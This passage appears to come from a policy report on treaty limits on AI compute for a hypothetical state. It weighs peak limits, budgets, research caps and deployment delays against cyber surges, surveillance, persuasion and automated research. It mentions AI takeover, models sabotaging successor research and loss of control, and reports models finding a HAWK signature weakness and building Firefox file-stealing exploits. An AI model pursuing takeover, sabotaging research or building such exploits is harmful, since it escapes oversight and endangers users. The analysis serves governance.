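Converting chips by their peak rate also works badly. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* (2026) reports that Nvidia's GB300 did about 20 times as well on agent work as the Hopper generation, to which the H100 belongs. If that ratio is per chip, 8,000 GB300s can run eight times as many agents as 20,000 real H100s, although both fill State R's cap exactly. Nvidia's own tests also show large gains. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek-V4-PRO AI测试* (2026) gives the GB300 15 times the output per megawatt of the H200,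 a later Hopper chip. Koparkar's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (2026) puts the next generation, Vera Rubin, at up to 30 times the GB300. That last figure is a vendor's best case, but even a fraction of it would far exceed the gain in arithmetic speed.

Across the whole industry the gap is smaller. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore run about 1.8 times as many agents as a year before. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that includes memory and the links between chips. If the parties care about the number of agents, they should convert chips with an index like this one and update it for each new generation.

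### A cyber operation that needs a surge

Suppose State R wants to attack many companies and agencies in a rival country before their security teams can warn one another. It plans to run 200,000 agents for five days, which takes 24 million chip-hours, or 14% of its annual budget.

| Limit | Share of the work done in five days | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | 100% | 5 days |
| 30-day bucket | 70% | 20 days |
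| 30-day bucket with a peak limit of 60,000 | 30% | 20 days |
| Peak limit of 20,000 | 10% | 50 days |

The annual budget permits the operation outright. The bucket delays its completion, but State R can still do most of the work before anyone responds. Only the peak limit restricts the operation in its first few days, which are the days that matter in a surprise attack.

A surge of agents is also easier to assemble than a burst of training. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* notes that inference occupies only a few racks, for seconds to minutes at a time, so State R doesn't need one enormous site. It could book 2,048 chips, the most that AWS rents to one customer in short reservations, under each of 98 names. To enforce a peak limit, inspectors would have to add up these bookings across all hosts. An exemption for chips that answer users' requests would also cover the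 attack, because an attacking agent's requests look much like a customer's on a bill.

State R could avoid renting chips by paying a foreign AI company for access to its model. If the treaty counts this use against the home state of the company that holds the chips, none of it counts against State R. AI companies already limit their customers' use, and *Beyond Training* (2026) treats these limits as a possible tool of governance. Anthropic limits each organisation's requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI adds daily limits and refuses further requests once a customer reaches any limit, so its system resembles a peak limit combined with a budget. Because these limits apply to each organisation separately, a government could get around them by opening accounts through many front companies.

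How much a surge achieves is open to dispute. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel greatly increase capability. That doubt is strongest for a single hard problem that can't be split into parts. Attacks on thousands of separate networks are easy to run in parallel, since an agent inside one company's systems rarely needs to wait for an agent inside another's.

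### Steady surveillance and persuasion

Mass surveillance runs at about the same rate every day, so a peak limit of 20,000 chips and a budget of 175.2 million chip-hours restrict it equally. If State R wanted a trillion-parameter model to read everything that 50 million people write, at 5,000 tokens per person per day, it would need 5 × 10²³ operations a day. At 40% utilisation, which is more realistic for reading than for writing, this would occupy 73% of State R's chips and leave the rest for its companies, hospitals and universities to share.

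But State R hardly needs its best model to flag suspicious messages. A model with 30 billion parameters could read the same text on about 440 chips, or 2% of the allowance. The limits therefore restrict how carefully the state can read messages, but barely affect its ability to read them.

Persuasion takes more computing because the model has to write. If people read five tokens a second, one chip can hold about ten conversations at once, and State R could talk to 4.8 million people for an hour each day. Both limits again allow the same number of conversations if the campaign lasts all year, but not if State R concentrates it before an election. Under an annual budget, State R could save its whole allowance for the last 30 days, rent 243,000 chips and talk to 58 million people a day. A peak limit would hold it to 4.8 million a day.

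### Automated AI research

AI research once used chips mainly to run experiments. It now also uses them to run the agents that plan the experiments and write the code. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson measures the use of these agents by what OpenAI's researchers would have paid for them at the company's public prices.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of how the two combine:

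software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing^0.45

Doubling the agents without adding chips for experiments raises progress by only 46%, because the agents have more ideas than they can test. If all of State R's researchers were agents, State R would make the most progress by running 11,000 of them and keeping 9,000 chips for experiments.

The exponents add up to one, so using 25 times as many chips for a 25th of the time should give the same total progress. In the formula, the budget therefore determines the amount of progress, and the peak limit affects only how quickly it happens. In practice the burst would probably achieve less, because researchers need the results of one experiment before they can design the next, and 14.6 days leave time for few rounds of experiments. An annual budget is therefore a more useful restraint on research than on a cyber attack.

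It is uncertain how strongly computing limits research. In the model of *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth of computing also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. The paper acknowledges that its central assumption is contestable, because it rules out rapid progress from software alone. Taken literally, the model implies that a state whose computing stayed constant would make no progress, which is hard to believe if the state can read other countries' papers.

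*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogs 36 innovations used in the language models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the total operations and the hardware speed used to develop each one. Among the innovations that used significant resources, the requirements doubled each year. Even so, Barnett doubts that caps on computing would be enough by themselves.

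### Aguirre's limit on speed

Most treaty proposals concentrate on training, but Aguirre's proposed rate cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s applies to finished systems. Aguirre proposes it because he expects people to lose control of very fast AI systems, just as a chief executive could not keep up with a staff that worked a hundred times as fast.

The limit would apply to a whole system of connected models and software. Developers would initially report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attach cryptographic proof of the operations and the rate to every output. Chips could help enforce the limit. A governing body could restrict which chips may connect to each other, or switch a model off by withholding licence keys like those described earlier.

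If each agent uses 10¹⁴ operations per second, the proposed rate limit allows a million connected agents. The burst on 500,000 chips would use half of the limit. State R's usual 20,000 agents would use 2%, although they would have to be reported if they formed one system. The limit also doesn't rule out the situation that worries Aguirre, because a single agent working a hundred times as fast as the ones assumed here would need 10¹⁶ operations per second, one ten-thousandth of the limit.

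Aguirre describes the figure as adjustable and calls computing a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. Unless the limit is quite low, he doesn't expect it to prevent AI that could seriously disrupt society. As a treaty rule, the limit is better suited to stopping one gigantic system than to stopping many ordinary agents.

### Capping research or delaying new models

The AI Futures Project has proposed limiting what computing is used for. Dean and Larsen would cap the share of a company's computing that goes into capabilities research, including training stronger models, running experiments, producing data and running the agents that help with these. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a period of very fast progress driven by AI's own research) by one year. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent an AI takeover,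 and want governments to use it to agree on something more durable.

A limit set as a percentage of total computing weakens as the total grows. If a company cut research from 64% of its computing to 15%, but its total computing grew 2.5-fold a year, its research computing would return to the old level after 19 months. State R's total is fixed, so the same rule sets an absolute limit of 26.3 million chip-hours a year, equivalent to 3,000 chips running constantly, for agents, experiments and training together.

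*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier version that sets minimum shares for particular uses. A company might have to use 70% of its computing to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes, which leaves 5% for everything else. For State R, that 5% would be 1,000 chips.

The main alternative is to delay a company's internal use of the new models it trains. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, prefers this to a cap on research computing. Developers could still use all their chips for research, but only with help from older models. Lifland and colleagues suggest limiting them to models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The delay would also postpone the point at which a model is capable enough to sabotage the research that produces its successor.

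annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, describes how it could work. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights. For a fixed number of days afterwards, starting at ten and possibly rising to 90, the company may use that version only for safety testing. It may continue to train the model in the meantime, because a ban on that would encourage developers to submit fewer versions for testing.

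Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has recommended a waiting period of 60 to 90 days and promised to try one of 14 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates the effects:

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period of 60–90 days | About 2 months | 3.5–5 months |
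| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians of wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer period generously assumes that the period starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. The cap looks stronger by comparison, at one year. But both estimates come from the organisation that proposed the cap, they refer to different milestones, and a nine-month wait would presumably do more than a 90-day one. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, from the same project, elifland and romeo (2026) are less confident in the cap than a comparison of the medians would imply. They rate it as similar to the delay or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two, since the cap slows research immediately while the delay has longer-lasting benefits.

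Tadepalli's work gives some independent support to the cap. METR had attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also buy more chips for their experiments. Allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half. If so, a rule that leaves all the research chips running misses much of what caused the acceleration.

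Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, questions whether the computing has to be taken from research. In Gan's economic model, moving computing from customers to safety research early lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% with a lower starting risk. The best rule that also cuts capabilities research improves on this by less than one percentage point. The result depends on the condition that the regulator may delay each new capability only up to a deadline, which the AI Futures Project would reject. The model therefore can't show what a much longer delay would achieve.

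The cap has a practical advantage over a delay in a treaty because inspectors can state it in chip-hours and enter it in State R's annual statement. They can't measure a delay this way, since two identical clusters may use the same power and appear on the same kind of bill while one runs last year's model and the other runs last week's. To check a delay, inspectors would need to verify the model weights.

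### Permitted and restricted work on the same chips

One objection to a research cap is that someone must sort chip-hours into permitted and restricted work, though both run on the same hardware. A chip can answer a customer's question in one second and help a researcher design a better model in the next. Inspectors don't need to make this distinction under a peak limit or a total budget.

Dean and Larsen reply that records can distinguish research from answering customers, even if the hardware cannot. The logs in their disclosure procedure would list the jobs that each agent started, so a company couldn't disguise an experiment by having an agent launch it. Answers to customers count as research if the company later trains on them.

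The proposal doesn't define capabilities research precisely, and Dean and Larsen admit there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little as long as nothing on the permitted side can advance capabilities much. The loopholes that worry them most are research run on computing that is missing from the company's own records and research filed under another heading. Some customers' contracts also forbid the company to keep their data, so an auditor has no transcripts from those customers to read.

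Even with more thorough auditing, the hoped-for error of 6% is large compared with a 15% cap. If that means 6% of all computing, a company that reported 15% might really be using 21%, or 1.4 times the cap. Such auditing is good enough for a company that wants to show good faith, but a treaty between rivals would need a lower cap or a better audit. Lifland and colleagues avoid some of the sorting by requiring companies to publish, with few exceptions, the code and results of anything they count as safety research, so a company has little reason to hide its best ideas in that category.

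### Hazards that need little computing

Some dangerous work takes so little compute that none of these limits affects it. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures that quantum computers should not be able to forge. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 of usage.

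At the October 2026 rental price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $100,000 buys about 36,500 chip-hours. That is 0.02% of State R's annual budget, which would cover 4,800 such projects. Using those hours over 60 hours would take 608 chips, which is 3% of a 20,000-chip peak limit and fewer than the roughly 760 H100s at which the American remote-access rule begins to apply. The true number of chips is probably lower, because the price of using a model normally covers more than chip rental.

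Finding a weakness in a signature scheme took one of the strongest models in existence, and its developer could decide who used it. Nobody has that control over a model whose weights can be downloaded. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report an experiment with one such model, GLM 5.3. Software companies publish security fixes before all their users have installed them, and an attacker can study a fix to learn what it repairs. Working without human help in a closed test environment, GLM 5.3 did this for six recent versions of the Firefox browser and built web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. They could not repeat the result with Chrome, though they think a stronger model or better instructions might succeed.

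Each Firefox attack cost about $1,000, or 365 chip-hours at the same rental price. One H100-equivalent could supply that in 15 days, and the 16 that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could supply it in 23 hours. The parties would have to cut State R's budget below a 24th of a chip to rule out even one such attack.

Biological design tools, which are models trained on protein or DNA sequences, can also be small. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter and token, training one with a billion parameters on a trillion letters of sequence takes 6 × 10²¹ operations. State R's chips would finish in 13 minutes, and the run would stay below even the MIRI draft's threshold for monitoring. Special rules for these tools would cover only part of what biologists use. Bogaart and colleagues report that biologists now acknowledge using general language models almost as often as specialised ones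 such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. They mostly use the general models to review literature, write and program, and in a chip-hour account this work looks the same as it would in any other office.
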